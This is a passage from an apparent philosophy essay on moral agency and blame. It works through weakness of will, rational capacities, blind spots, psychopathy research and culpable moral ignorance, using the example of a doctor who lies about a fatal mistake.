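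He also objects that the constraint can make error look like a second power, equal to the power to get things right. If being an agent consisted as much in being able to violate a principle as in being able to follow it, there would be no reason why agents as such should be committed to following it. Gilbert Ryle had similarly argued that anyone who can spell can also misspell, but that misspelling is a liability and not a further skill.

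Fix agrees about powers but tries to keep a strong form of the constraint. Only a being that can walk can trip, he points out, and error in general is something that can happen in the use of a capacity. He thinks it can happen even to a perfectly rational human being, who might build a sandcastle with flawless skill and lose it to a freak wave. This account may save the constraint for action in general, but it does little to save it for ethics. If a perfectly good woman breaks a promise because a sinkhole opens under her, nobody would call that a serious moral error. Fix accepts that a perfected will has no internal defects, and he sets aside how to understand deliberate violations. The doctor's lie was deliberate, so tripping is not a good model for it.

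The dissertation *Ethics and the Possibility of Failure* (2009) bases the constraint on the reactive attitudes that Strawson described, and argues that neither facts about rules nor the moral importance of alternatives can justify it. This seems a promising basis for a constraint on moral norms in particular, because resentment and gratitude would have much less point if people could only ever treat one another well.

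On any of these versions, someone who can do wrong can still be subject to moral norms, and an actual wrong is not by itself a reason to doubt that the norm applied. But the constraint requires only that error be possible. The doctor, who lies once, satisfies it, as does someone who could lie but never does, or someone who lies at every opportunity. Fix pairs the constraint with a success condition, known as "ought implies can", on which a principle applies only to those who can comply with it. Together, the two conditions rule out only beings that cannot fail and beings that cannot succeed, so they set no limit on how often or how badly a moral agent may fail.

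### Watson's three drinkers

If the doctor could have been honest, something must explain why she was not. Gary Watson raised this difficulty in 1977 with an example that Smith later took up in *Rational Capacities* (2004). A woman takes another drink, although it will leave her unfit to meet some of her obligations. The reckless drinker knows this and thinks the drink is worth it. The weak drinker thinks it is not worth it and drinks anyway. The compelled drinker also thinks it is not worth it, but she has a desire to drink that she cannot resist. Most people would blame the reckless and weak drinkers, though for different things, and excuse the compelled one.

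The reckless drinker is easy to tell from the other two because she acts on her own judgement, but it is much harder to say how the weak drinker differs from the compelled one. The obvious answer, that the weak drinker could have resisted, leaves it puzzling that she did not, since she thought she should and had everything she needed to do it. She begins to look reckless if she decided not to bother, and compelled if she did her best and the desire was too much for her. Hieronymi (2007) explains Watson's doubt in *Rational Capacity as a Condition on Blame*: it is equally natural to think that, given the weakness of her will, she could not have resisted either.

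Watson judges the woman by a normal standard of self-control rather than by what she could have done at the time. People normally acquire certain skills of resisting temptation as they grow up, and we expect one another to acquire and keep them. The weak drinker gives in to a desire that someone with normal self-control would have resisted, while the compelled drinker gives in to one that even such a person would have failed to resist. Hieronymi compares such standards to a hymn, which should be within the vocal range of an average congregation but need not suit every singer.

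Watson accepts that the weak drinker may have been unable to resist drinking, but still holds her responsible if she could and should have developed normal self-control beforehand. This account fits someone who has neglected her self-control for years better than the doctor, whose record suggests that she developed it long ago. Her fear that night may have been enough to overcome most decent people, in which case Watson's standard excuses her. Otherwise, we still do not know why she failed to use the normal self-control she had.

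### Smith's account of rational capacities

Smith thinks that we may blame the reckless drinker only if she, as an individual, could have believed otherwise, and the weak drinker only if she could have controlled herself. By "could," he means that she had the rational capacity to do so at the time. He explains this kind of capacity with an example that involves no drink or wrongdoing, and Hieronymi follows the example step by step.

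Smith imagines two men who are each asked a crucial question in the middle of a philosophical argument and have no answer. Ignorant John goes home and learns the answer by reading some papers on the topic. Blanking John thinks of the answer as he drives home, and is annoyed with himself because it is so obvious. It seems that Blanking John could have answered when he was asked, but Ignorant John could not.

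Smith looks for what makes this true. He sets aside the suggestion that there must be a possible situation, with exactly the same past and laws of nature, in which Blanking John answers. If we allow small differences in the past, we might say that Blanking John came closer to answering than Ignorant John did, because less would have had to be different. But suppose Blanking John blanked because an evil scientist had tampered with his brain. Removing the scientist might take a bigger change than removing Ignorant John's ignorance, and by this test Ignorant John would then wrongly count as the one who could have answered.

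We could try to avoid this problem by comparing only the relevant features of the two men's brains. Smith rejects this too, because of a third character, Fluky John, who gets the answer in a flash and has no idea where it came from. A very small change in Ignorant John's brain might have given him the same sort of flash, and that change might even be smaller than the one Blanking John needed to remember. But a lucky flash would not show that Ignorant John had been able to answer.

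Smith concludes that no capacity consists in a single possibility. Blanking John could have answered because he would have answered a whole range of similar questions, including the same question in other words or a little later. Ignorant John and Fluky John would have kept failing. Smith adds that something in Blanking John's make-up must explain all these correct answers together. If a separate quirk produced each answer, and only in response to that exact wording, he would lack the capacity however many answers he got right.

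This test is stricter than moderate responsiveness because one possible success is not enough to pass. Fred, the agoraphobic, would probably fail, while the ordinary shoplifter would pass if he usually leaves things on the shelf when he sees good reason to.

Cohen and Handfield (2010), in *Rational Capacities, Resolve, and Weakness of Will*, describe the two capacities on which Smith relies: the capacity to form the judgement that the evidence supports, and the capacity to form a desire in line with that judgement. These correspond roughly to receptivity and reactivity. The reckless drinker fails to use her capacity to judge. The weak drinker judges correctly but fails to use her capacity to desire accordingly. The compelled drinker lacks this second capacity, at least where drink is concerned.

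To find out whether the reckless drinker had the capacity to judge correctly, Smith asks whether she would have reached the right view on a range of similar evidence. He first leaves out her emotions, then includes them. Suppose she hates herself, can neither admit it nor get rid of it, and would have misjudged every similar case because of it. Then her self-hatred explains the mistake, and Smith thinks it would be inappropriate to blame her.

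His answer to Watson's question about what explains the failure is brief. We may find a partial explanation, for instance that the woman did not think about what had happened on earlier evenings. But if she is to blame, she could have thought about those evenings, and her failure to do so also needs explaining. In the end we can say only that she blanked, and any further explanation belongs to brain science.

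Blanking shows how someone could have an ability throughout the minute in which she fails to use it. But it describes the doctor's conduct poorly, because she altered a chart, invented a story and told it to a grieving family. People blank on a name or a step in an argument, but seldom during a careful deception. Smith could say that the doctor blanked on something smaller, such as the idea of ringing a colleague for advice. But she still saw that the family was owed the truth, or at least could have seen it whenever she looked at them, and her not ringing anyone doesn't explain why that failed to move her.

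Cohen and Handfield add a third capacity, resolve, which is the capacity to keep to an intention after making a decision. Their example is a diner who has finally chosen the salmon and must not change his order when other dishes go past. The doctor may have judged that the family should know, decided to tell them, and then lost her nerve outside the waiting room. That would identify her failure more precisely, but it would not explain why she lost her nerve.

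They also give an example that shows how little a single success can prove. A man has learned to recite pi to 167 decimal places. On the day of a contest, his nervous benefactor takes control of his vocal cords through an implant and makes him say the right digits. The man has the capacity to recite them, but he does not use it. Similarly, if the doctor had told the truth only because she was terrified of auditors, she would not have been using her capacity to respond to what the family was owed. Whether she did right or wrong on one night is weak evidence of her capacity, and we also need to know how she came to act as she did.

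### Whether such a capacity matters to blame

Hieronymi allows that Smith may have explained the difference between the Johns, but she doubts that this difference has much to do with blame, because nobody blames Blanking John. Smith can reply that an unused capacity is necessary but not sufficient for blame. He then has to say why it is necessary, and Hieronymi thinks that neither of the usual ways of understanding blame provides a reason.

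If blame is a kind of sanction, it seems fair only if the person had a real opportunity to avoid it. She may have lacked that opportunity even if she would have done better in many similar situations. Hieronymi compares this to a heart attack. A man may have one even though the structure of his cardiovascular system would have kept him well in many similar situations, and it does not follow that having it was up to him. Blanking John is arguably worse off, because on Smith's account only brain science explains his blanking, and it is hard to see what he could have done to prevent it.

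Blame may instead be a response to people's failure to take others properly into account. If so, Hieronymi argues, a failure that would hardly ever recur seems to call for less blame. The person with a settled contempt for others, whose failures are like Ignorant John's, gives us the most reason to change how we treat her.

Her objection about control is strong, and Smith's account has no obvious reply to it. Her point about rare failures is more convincing about trust than about blame. The patient's family might trust the doctor again sooner if they learned that she had never lied before, but they could still fully resent her for lying to them. A rare act can show serious disregard for the people it affects, as the doctor's lie did.

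Hieronymi herself holds that anyone who can take part in human relationships is open to moral demands. Taking part requires only very general capacities, such as being able to form and revise beliefs and intentions, to recognise one's own reasons, and to recognise that other people are conscious and have reasons too. A demand still applies to a person who is currently unable to meet it. If a man is so self-absorbed that he cannot respect his friend's interests even when she points them out, his inability may be part of what she resents.

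On this view, the doctor keeps her standing as a moral agent because one lie leaves all of those general capacities intact. But the view also implies that people can be to blame for failures they could not have avoided. Hieronymi accepts this, and calls it the doctrine of original sin. She points out that people often reach adulthood greedy, touchy and short-sighted, and that others must still live with them. Anyone who thinks people are to blame only if they were able to do better will find this hard to accept, and will want to know what that ability could be.

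### General and specific ability

When the patient's daughter tells the doctor "You could have told us", she means that the doctor could have told them that night, not just that the doctor is usually able to be honest. Philosophers call the first a specific ability and the second a general ability. A pianist on a train has the general ability to play the piano, because she would play it in ordinary circumstances with a piano in front of her, but she lacks the specific ability because she cannot play it there and then.

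The pianist lacks only an instrument, but the doctor had no such external obstacle, since she was in the room with the family and could speak. If she lacked the specific ability to tell the truth, the obstacle was in her own mind, and it is much less clear how to distinguish a mental obstacle from simply not telling the truth.

To blame someone for ignoring a reason, we seem to need to say that she was able to respond to it in those very circumstances, although she did not. Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit call this "the hard problem of responsibility" in a 2015 essay of that title. They propose that the capacity to respond to reasons depends partly on other people, rather than being fixed within a person. Others help sustain it by expecting things of us and holding us responsible, and part of having it is being sensitive to what they would say. When we tell the doctor that she could have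 done better, we are therefore partly urging her to do better, which helps maintain her capacity.

This idea has some merit, even if one doubts that it solves the problem. Hieronymi notes that people usually learn to write more smoothly or sing more beautifully because someone demands more of them than they can yet do, and morality is not obviously different. A parent who tells a child "You could have shared" may be slightly exaggerating what the child was able to do, but hearing it may help the child become able to share.

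But the doctor can object that even if blaming her now makes her more honest next year, it does not show that she was able to be honest on the night. McGeer and Pettit can reply that other people's expectations were already at work then. She knew what her colleagues and the family would think of a doctor who lied, and her sensitivity to this helped make her able to tell the truth. But the same sensitivity also gave her a motive to lie. She feared blame for the overdose, and altered the chart so that nobody could blame her for anything. The prospect of being held responsible supports honesty when a person expects others to find out, but can undermine it when she thinks she can stop them. So the proposal explains well how people acquire and keep the general ability, but accounts less convincingly for the specific ability to use it on a given occasion.

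### Blind spots

In a doctoral thesis and the paper *Reasons-responsiveness, modality and rational blind spots* (Heering, 2023), David Heering argues that no general pattern of responsiveness can make someone responsible for a particular act. Achilles was invulnerable, and nearly every blow would have left him unharmed, but an arrow in the heel could still wound him. Many ordinary things have similar exceptions. A sturdy rock may break if someone hits it at exactly the right angle, and this is not a fluke, because it would break every time someone hit it that way.

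*Actual Control* (Heering 2020) describes two people who have a capacity and fail to use it. Razvan is a level-headed man who can usually tell whether there is evidence that his spouse is unfaithful. But when he sees his spouse smile at another man with a certain tilt of the head, jealousy overcomes him and he cannot see the reasons for trust. One day this happens, and he decides to end the relationship. This is a failure of receptivity, because he does not recognize the reasons he has. Milena is normally calm and very good at restraining herself when people annoy her, except with a man called David. One day she launches into a vicious tirade against him, even though she sees perfectly well that she should not abuse him. Her failure is one of reactivity, since she recognizes the reason but does not act on it.

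Razvan and Milena would both have done what they had reason to do in nearly all similar situations. If the smile had been slightly different, Razvan would have judged the evidence fairly. If anyone but David had been annoying her, Milena would have held her tongue. So they meet any standard that requires them to respond to reasons in a suitable proportion of situations. But Heering argues that on these occasions Razvan could not see the reasons and Milena could not act on them, so neither had the control that responsibility requires. If he is right, a general responsiveness to reasons cannot be what makes a person responsible for a particular act.

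Smith could reply that his test includes the person's emotions, and that if we hold Razvan's jealousy fixed, he may well misjudge the whole range of cases. But it is hard to say which facts we should hold fixed. Razvan has the capacity if we vary the smile, but lacks it if we hold both the smile and the jealousy fixed. If we hold everything fixed, only the actual situation is left, and then nobody who does wrong had the capacity to do right. A defender of moderate responsiveness who says that Razvan's jealousy was a different mechanism faces a similar difficulty, because they have to say which mechanism produced an act.

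Heering's alternative is to ask whether the reason explains the act in the right way, without asking what would have happened in other circumstances. This works well for good conduct. If a doctor told a family the truth because they were owed it, that reason explains what she did, and it hardly matters how she would have acted in other cases. The test is harder to apply to wrongdoing. If she lied instead, the reason she ignored does not explain her lie. A defender would have to distinguish using a capacity badly from being unable to use it, as we distinguish a walker who stumbles from someone whose legs have gone numb. That distinction seems real, but it again raises Watson's question of how the weak drinker differs from the compelled one.

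Blind spots cast doubt on whether people are to blame for particular acts much more than on whether they are moral agents. Heering's argument requires that Razvan and Milena keep their general ability, since they count against the pattern theories only because they fit the pattern. If moral agency depends on general ability, they are still moral agents. We can tell Razvan that he has been unfair, and he can understand this and apologise, because his blindness covers very little. His blindness works more like an excuse for what he did than an exemption.

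Even the excuse may be incomplete. Heering allows in a note that people like Razvan and Milena may still be open to appraisal on other grounds, for example because their acts reveal something about their characters. On Hieronymi's view, resentment of a person can be legitimate even if she could not restrain herself, so David may be entitled to resent Milena. If Milena knows beforehand that David has this effect on her, she can also respond to the reasons for leaving the room when he arrives, and she may be to blame if she stays.

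The doctor might have a blind spot too. If she had never before had to tell a family that her mistake had killed someone, she could have been honest for twenty years and still been unable to make that admission. Her later record would not settle the matter unless she made another fatal mistake. It would help to know whether she would have told the truth that night with a little more sleep, or to a family she knew better, but we cannot learn this from one lie. So we can be fairly confident that she had the general ability to be honest, but much less confident that she had the specific ability to be honest about this death. This gives us good grounds for treating her as a moral agent and weaker grounds for deciding exactly how much to blame her.

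A gap can also be too wide to count as a blind spot. If psychologists are right that small features of a situation often affect whether people help others, most of us probably have several narrow gaps and are still moral agents. The judge who is unfair only to defendants from one minority may have a wider one. If he were blind to the interests of everyone outside his family, it would be more accurate to say that he lacked the ability to respond to other people's interests than that he had it with exceptions.

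## When insensitivity to moral reasons does undermine agency

Suppose a surgeon at the doctor's hospital kills a patient through carelessness, alters the notes and lies to the family. He isn't frightened, and he has done much the same several times before. When the disciplinary panel asks what was wrong with lying, he says that the hospital forbids it. When someone asks whether lying would have been all right without that rule, he supposes so. The doctor who falsified her chart already knew why the family's claim to the truth mattered, so the panel could appeal to that understanding, but the surgeon may not have it.

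If someone really cannot see a family's grief as counting against a lie, he lacks something that moral agency requires. His honesty on other days would not show that he has it, since he may have been honest only because a rule required it. Philosophers discuss two groups who might be like this: psychopaths, and people raised to believe that certain others do not matter.

### Whether psychopaths are exempt from blame

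Psychopathy is a personality disorder that psychologists usually diagnose with a checklist of twenty traits, including superficial charm, impulsiveness, lack of empathy and lack of remorse. Each trait scores up to two points, and a total of 30 is enough for a diagnosis. The average person scores about 4, and fewer than one person in a hundred is a psychopath. Psychopaths do not usually have delusions or obvious intellectual impairment, so they are unlike the people we ordinarily exempt. But Hervey Cleckley, the psychiatrist whose work shaped the modern diagnosis, compared them to the colour-blind. In *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, Sackris quotes Cleckley's description of a patient who could repeat moral words and say glibly that he understood them, although goodness and evil had no power to move him.

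Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, sets out the usual argument for exempting psychopaths from blame. Psychopaths lack empathy, so they do not see that another person's suffering is itself a reason not to cause it. They know there is a rule against hurting people, but to them it is like the rule against parking on a double yellow line. Blaming someone for ignoring a demand is unfair if he cannot grasp its point, so psychopaths are not to blame for violating moral demands. The exemption may extend to ordinary conventions. Jumping a queue is wrong partly because other people have relied on the rule, and someone who cannot see why their inconvenience matters will miss this too.

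Gary Watson's idea that blame is a form of moral address supports the claim about fairness. If the family's resentment is a demand addressed to the surgeon, he has to be able to understand it as a demand. He might understand it only as a warning that they could make trouble for him.

David Shoemaker reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing two kinds of responsibility. An act is attributable to a person if it expresses his character, and he is accountable for it if resentment and punishment are appropriate responses. Shoemaker thinks that psychopaths' cruelty is attributable to them, but that they are not accountable for it because they lack empathy. On this view, we can criticize the surgeon as callous without being entitled to resent him.

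The main reply is that ill will is enough for blame. T. M. Scanlon and Nomy Arpaly base responsibility on the attitudes that a person's acts express, and Matthew Talbert has defended blaming psychopaths on similar grounds. The surgeon knew that the family wanted the truth and treated this as unimportant. They resent this, and they need not first find out whether he was able to care. This reply explains why cold indifference usually makes people angrier than weakness does. It is less clear that someone who cannot see why others matter is showing them disregard. Nobody resents a shark for having no regard for swimmers. A defender can reply that the surgeon, unlike a shark, judges what counts as a reason, and that he considered the family's wishes and decided they counted for nothing.

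Levy grants, for the sake of argument, that blame depends on attitudes, but denies that psychopaths' attitudes are bad enough to deserve full blame. If a psychopath has learned that hurting people is wrong without appreciating what it is to be hurt, he does not mean by his act what an ordinary attacker would mean. Levy also argues that to intend harm to a person, as opposed to an animal, one must understand what makes persons valuable. He thinks psychopaths cannot understand this because they are bad at mental time travel, the ability to relive one's past and imagine one's future.

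This argument seems stronger for some wrongs than for others. Someone who hits a stranger may intend only to cause pain, which an animal can also feel. But the surgeon lied to control what the family believed about a death, so that they would not complain. His lie depended on their being people who ask questions and make plans. He may not have valued this about them, but he understood it well enough to exploit it.

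Ramirez (2013), in *Psychopathy, Moral Reasons, and Responsibility*, argues for a position between full blame and exemption. Even if psychopaths are morally blind, they can express hateful or contemptible values, and reactions such as contempt remain appropriate. This is plausible, but we can feel contempt for someone without demanding anything of them. Contempt could therefore be appropriate towards the surgeon even if he were not a moral agent in the sense that includes the capacity to be responsible.

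Psychopaths also raise a difficulty for Fischer and Ravizza, who require a responsible agent to recognise some moral reasons (receptivity) but treat acting on reasons (reactivity) as one general ability. Ramirez (2015), in *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath*, argues that receptivity divides into at least two subsystems, and that reactivity therefore does too. A natural division is between self-interested reasons and reasons that depend on caring about someone else. The surgeon would then be like the shoplifter, whose fear of the guard did not show that he could act out of concern for the owner.

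A defender of Fischer and Ravizza could say that the surgeon's executive power is intact but he sees no moral reasons to act on. Ramirez objects that Fischer and Ravizza's earlier attempts to deal with such problems rely on internalism about reasons, roughly the view that a consideration is a reason for someone only if it could motivate him. They want their theory to be neutral about internalism. Ramirez concludes that a theory based on mechanisms must explain how several systems of receptivity and reactivity combine into the single mechanism for which, on that theory, people are responsible.

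### The evidence about psychopaths

All of this assumes that psychopaths cannot grasp moral reasons. For many years the best-known evidence came from a 1995 study by the psychologist James Blair, which used a task that developmental psychologists had designed for children. Children as young as three say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that hitting someone is wrong even if the teacher allows it. Psychologists call the first kind of rule conventional and the second moral.

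According to *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies*, Blair's participants were psychiatric hospital patients legally classified as having psychopathic disorder. They heard eight short stories about school. In the four moral stories, a child hit another, knocked another over, smashed the school piano or took someone's bag. In the four conventional ones, a boy wore a skirt, two children talked in class, a child walked out without permission and a child turned his back on the teacher. After each story, an interviewer asked whether the act was all right, how bad it was, why it was bad, and whether it would be all right if the teacher said anybody could do it.

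The psychopaths tended not to distinguish the two kinds of story, and they were less likely to mention the victim's welfare. Unlike the surgeon, they said that everything was wrong, including talking in class with the teacher's permission. Blair thought they answered this way because they saw all rules as mere conventions but wanted to look reformed, in the hope of early release. Levy points out that one could just as well conclude that they saw all rules as moral. The sample was also small.

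*Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl, 2012) tested 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy, using a task changed so that calling everything wrong would no longer help. The researchers told the prisoners that half of the acts on a list were wrong regardless of the rules, and asked them to pick out which. A prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he did, but IQ and some individual components of psychopathy did help predict it. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

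Levy thinks the new task tested whether prisoners knew which acts most people would consider wrong regardless of the rules, which they could know without sharing that view. An anthropologist can learn which acts a society regards as sacrilege without believing that any of them is. Telling the prisoners that exactly half the acts belonged in each category also made the task easier. Levy notes that intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variation in performance, and that prisoners with more of the emotional traits of psychopathy did worse. His criticism is good, but it weakens only the claim that psychopaths have normal moral understanding and does not restore Blair's evidence that they lack it.

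Dolan and Fullam (2010), in *Moral/conventional transgression distinction and psychopathy in conduct disordered adolescent offenders*, gave Blair's eight stories to 115 boys in secure care or young offenders' institutions in England. When the usual rules applied, the 45 boys with high psychopathy scores distinguished moral from conventional acts as well as the others did. When the teacher gave permission, they did so less well than the 31 boys with middling scores. The high scorers also tended to judge both kinds of act more permissible than the 39 low scorers did, whereas Blair's adults had condemned everything. The researchers kept the boys' answers from custodial staff, so the boys had less reason to pretend. Perhaps some psychopaths do regard moral rules as less binding and say so when it is safe, as Levy predicts. But these were adolescents, and most of the differences were in leniency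 rather than in the ability to tell the two kinds of rule apart.

Other research has used different tests. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants in total. Some studies used dilemmas about harming one person to save several. In others, participants ranked reasons for and against an act such as stealing a drug for a dying wife. The overall correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement was 0.14, so psychopathy accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation. In unpublished studies, the correlation was only 0.03 and not statistically significant.

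These figures count strongly against the idea that psychopaths cannot make moral judgements at all, but they have two limitations. When scoring the dilemmas, the researchers treated willingness to sacrifice one person for several as a sign of abnormality, although many philosophers think it is the right answer. Most of the samples also consisted of students or other members of the public, few of whom can have been clinical psychopaths. A weak correlation across ordinary people is compatible with severe incapacity in a few.

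Psychopathic traits may affect what people would do more than what they judge acceptable. Tassy, Deruelle, Mancini and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, gave 102 students moral dilemmas and asked whether a harmful act was acceptable and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would do it, but no more likely to call it acceptable. This fits the old suggestion that psychopaths know right from wrong but do not care. It would also fit Levy's anthropologist, who can say what is acceptable without being guided by it.

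Sinnott-Armstrong, one of the researchers behind the 2012 prison study, now thinks that psychopaths are not accountable. In *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, he argues that knowing an act is wrong differs from appreciating it, and that appreciation requires automatic negative attitudes towards wrongdoing. He and his collaborators showed prisoners words such as "murder" and measured whether these triggered negative responses in under a second. The words triggered such responses in prisoners with low psychopathy scores, but only weakly or not at all in those with high scores. Unpleasant words with no moral meaning had their normal effect on the high scorers.

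This is better evidence than an interview, because people cannot easily fake such fast responses. But it supports his conclusion only if appreciating a moral reason requires a response of this kind. A judge who has tried hundreds of murderers may react less to the word "murder" than she once did, and nobody would infer that she no longer understands what is wrong with murder. The test may instead measure an emotion that usually accompanies moral understanding and helps people acquire it.

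Some reviewers doubt that a specific moral incapacity exists. Sackris argues that people judge moral questions with the same general capacity they use for other questions, so moral judgement could not fail on its own. He adds that neuroscientists who claim to have located the fault disagree about where it is. An analysis of 25 brain-imaging studies found no reduced activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, although an earlier analysis that shared 16 of those studies had found a reduction. This disagreement is a good reason for caution, but Sackris's main argument goes too far, because a person with excellent general judgement can still judge one subject badly if he lacks the information it requires. If empathy is how most people learn why suffering matters, a lack of it could damage moral judgement even if the brain has no separate moral faculty.

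Larsen (2022) suggests in *Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired?* that psychopaths are more likely to have reduced emotions than none, and that their moral judgements differ from other people's to a corresponding degree. Theories of psychopathy tend to assume that psychopaths have no emotions and so predict that they can make no moral judgements, which he thinks has led researchers to look for the wrong thing. If he is right, many psychopaths find it harder than other people do to respond to some moral reasons, which might lessen their blame without exempting them.

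The evidence therefore does not support exempting people from moral blame because they are psychopaths. The diagnosis would also be a poor guide to incapacity, because someone could score zero for lack of empathy and lack of remorse and still reach 30 points on other traits. Anyone who could not treat other people's interests as reasons would plausibly be exempt, and some psychopaths may be like this. If the surgeon is one of them, he is not a moral agent, although the hospital should still dismiss him. If he is only weakly sensitive to other people's interests, he is a moral agent who may deserve somewhat less blame. If he fully understands why the family matters and has decided to ignore it, he is fully responsible.

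### Moral ignorance and upbringing

A person can also fail to recognise moral reasons because of what others taught him. In *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, Wolf (1987) argues that responsibility requires sanity, which for her includes the ability to know right from wrong. Her example is JoJo, the son of a brutal dictator who adores him and keeps him at his side. JoJo grows up admiring his father, and as an adult he has people imprisoned or tortured on a whim. Nobody forces him to do this, and when he reflects on his values he is glad to have them. Wolf thinks he is not fully responsible, even though his acts express his deepest values, because his upbringing left him unable to see that those values are wrong.

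Wolf presents this verdict as one that people will find intuitive before adopting any theory. Faraci and Shoemaker (2010) tested this in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility* and found that people's intuitions do not seem to support her. This does not show that JoJo is responsible, since most people could be mistaken about him. But Wolf used the case as a counterexample to rival theories, and it is a weaker one if many people do not share her reaction.

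Wolf also doesn't tell us how far JoJo's insensitivity to moral reasons extends, which is what we would most need to know. JoJo loves his father and presumably thinks he owes him loyalty. If he would also keep a promise to a friend, or be ashamed of hurting a friend's child, then he can respond to some moral reasons but fails to extend them to his subjects. In that case he is a moral agent, and the question is whether his upbringing excuses what he does to them. If he regards everyone, including his father, only as useful or frightening, he is much closer to being exempt. It also matters whether he could learn. If a month among his victims' families would change his mind, he already had the ability to understand them but had never needed to use it in the palace.

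Slaveholders in societies that accepted slavery are a harder case, because many were morally competent in most areas of their lives. They could be loyal friends and loving parents, so they are not exempt. But some may have sincerely believed that owning people was not wrong. Gideon Rosen argued in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003) that such a belief can be a complete excuse. His example is an ancient Hittite lord who buys and sells slaves in a society where nobody questions the practice.

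Rosen argues that someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame only if he is to blame for being ignorant. He is to blame for that only if he culpably failed to do something earlier, such as reflect or ask questions. If he did not know that he ought to have done those things, we must ask whether that ignorance was his fault, and so on. We can stop only when we find a time when he knew he was doing wrong. There may never have been such a time for the lord, because nothing in his life gave him cause to examine slavery. He would then be blameless, although what he did to his slaves was terrible.

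This argument excuses far more than ancient slavery. Careless people often fail to check things without thinking that they should, and Rosen's reasoning would excuse them too, unless they had knowingly neglected an earlier duty. Anyone who bases blame on ill will can also reject the argument's starting point. A person who sees a child taken from her mother and sold, and thinks nothing of it, arguably shows disregard for them both, even if he sincerely believes the sale is permissible.

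Michele Moody-Adams objected in *Culture, Responsibility, and Affected Ignorance* (1994) to the idea that a culture can make its members unable to see that its practices are wrong. She thinks this apparent inability is often affected ignorance, in which people choose not to know what they could and should know. Slaveholders in the American South fit this description well. Many lived among people who condemned slavery, and they had a lot to lose by listening. Frederick Douglass pointed out in 1852 that Southern states punished slaves for crimes and made it illegal to teach them to read. Such laws make little sense unless legislators knew that slaves could understand a law and be guilty of breaking it.

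Rosen and Moody-Adams disagree less than they seem to, because someone who avoids a question usually suspects the answer. A planter who refuses to read an abolitionist pamphlet because it might trouble his conscience has some idea that he ought to read it, and Rosen could agree that he is to blame. They disagree mainly about how many slaveholders were like this planter, and about people who evaded the question so habitually that they never noticed doing it. Moody-Adams has the better case against the planter. Rosen's excuse is more persuasive for the Hittite lord if nobody around him objected to slavery, but the slaves presumably did, and the lord could see that they suffered. He is therefore best seen as a moral agent who may have a partial excuse for owning slaves, but none for any cruelty that his own society would have condemned.

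### Failing to act on a reason and being unable to treat it as one

The doctor differs from the surgeon, as he appears before the panel, because she could treat the family's grief as a reason and he could not. She did treat it as one, but acted out of fear instead. A person treats something as a reason only if it can affect what they decide, at least by making an act seem worse or harder to justify, even when nobody will find out. Knowing that other people count it as a reason is not enough. A person can treat a consideration as a reason in this sense and still act against it, as weak-willed people do, or weigh it badly, as prejudiced people often do.

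Slaveholders usually fail in a different way from the surgeon. A planter who would do anything to spare his daughter pain already treats suffering as a reason, but he discounts the suffering of the people he enslaves. He can discover that this is inconsistent, so arguing with him is worthwhile even if it seldom succeeds. If the surgeon treats nobody's suffering as a reason, he has no such inconsistency to discover. Insensitivity to a whole type of reason, whoever is affected, is therefore much stronger evidence against moral agency than insensitivity limited to a group of people, although the second kind may do far more harm.

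Interviews are a poor way to tell these people apart, because an intelligent person who treats no moral consideration as a reason could learn the right answers. It would be more informative to see how he acts in an unfamiliar situation when acting well is against his interests and nobody is watching, and whether he changes his mind when someone points out a harm he had overlooked. Ordinary moral agents often fail these tests too, so here again a pattern of failures matters more than any single one.

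Even complete information about a person's conduct might not settle some cases. Levy describes a suggestion by Manuel Vargas and Shaun Nichols that people who cannot appreciate reasons based on others' welfare might acquire moral knowledge in another way. Suppose a man feels nothing for others but sincerely believes that God forbids cruelty, and he is never cruel, even when he could get away with it. He treats the prohibition as a reason to avoid cruelty, but he does not treat the suffering that most people think explains the prohibition as a reason. If morality consists of divine commands, he responds to the reasons that matter. If it is about how we affect one another, he does what moral reasons require without responding to most of them, and it is unclear whether that is enough to make him a moral agent.

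## How much responsiveness is enough

The man who is never cruel because he believes that God forbids it responds to some moral reasons and misses many others. Whether he is a moral agent depends on how much responsiveness moral agency requires. People differ in how responsive they are. One sister notices when a guest feels left out, while the other needs prompting, and both respond to moral reasons better at forty than at fifteen. Yet we don't call the first sister more of a moral agent than the second. We treat moral agency as a status that a person either has or lacks, although the capacity it depends on comes in degrees.

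### Thresholds

John Rawls dealt with a similar problem in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He argued that everyone has an equal claim to justice because everyone is capable of a sense of justice and of a conception of their own good. Some people have more of these abilities than others, but Rawls held that this doesn't give them a greater claim, because the claim depends on what he called a range property. Being inside a circle is such a property, since points at different distances from the centre are all equally inside. Similarly, anyone who has the abilities to some minimum degree has the full claim to justice, and having more of them adds nothing.

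Rawls was writing about equality, but the idea fits moral agency well. If being a moral agent is a range property, the two sisters have the same status, although one is closer to the edge of the range. This also helps explain why people don't easily lose that status. The doctor's lie may show that she responds to moral reasons a little less well than her colleagues thought, but someone well inside the range can respond somewhat less well and still be a moral agent.

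Critics of Rawls, including Richard Arneson, have asked why the range property should matter more than the abilities themselves. If having enough of an ability gives someone a claim, it is odd that having more never strengthens it. Ian Carter answers that respecting people means treating them as opaque, so once we know they have enough of the ability, we should not look into how much more they have. This is a good reason for a state not to rank its citizens, but it works less well for blame, because we often look closely at what a wrongdoer could manage before deciding how much to blame her.

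Criminal lawyers have long had to combine a threshold for responsibility with degrees of responsibility above it. In the seventeenth century, the English judge Matthew Hale accepted that some people are partly insane but did not think this excused their crimes. George Mackenzie, writing in Scotland at about the same time, argued that it should reduce their punishment in proportion. In 1867 a Scottish judge, Lord Deas, told a jury that it could convict a man of culpable homicide instead of murder because of his state of mind. The man was still answerable for the killing, though less so than a murderer of sound mind. Similarly, we can hold that the doctor is fully a moral agent while leaving open how responsible she was for the lie.

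### Degrees of responsibility

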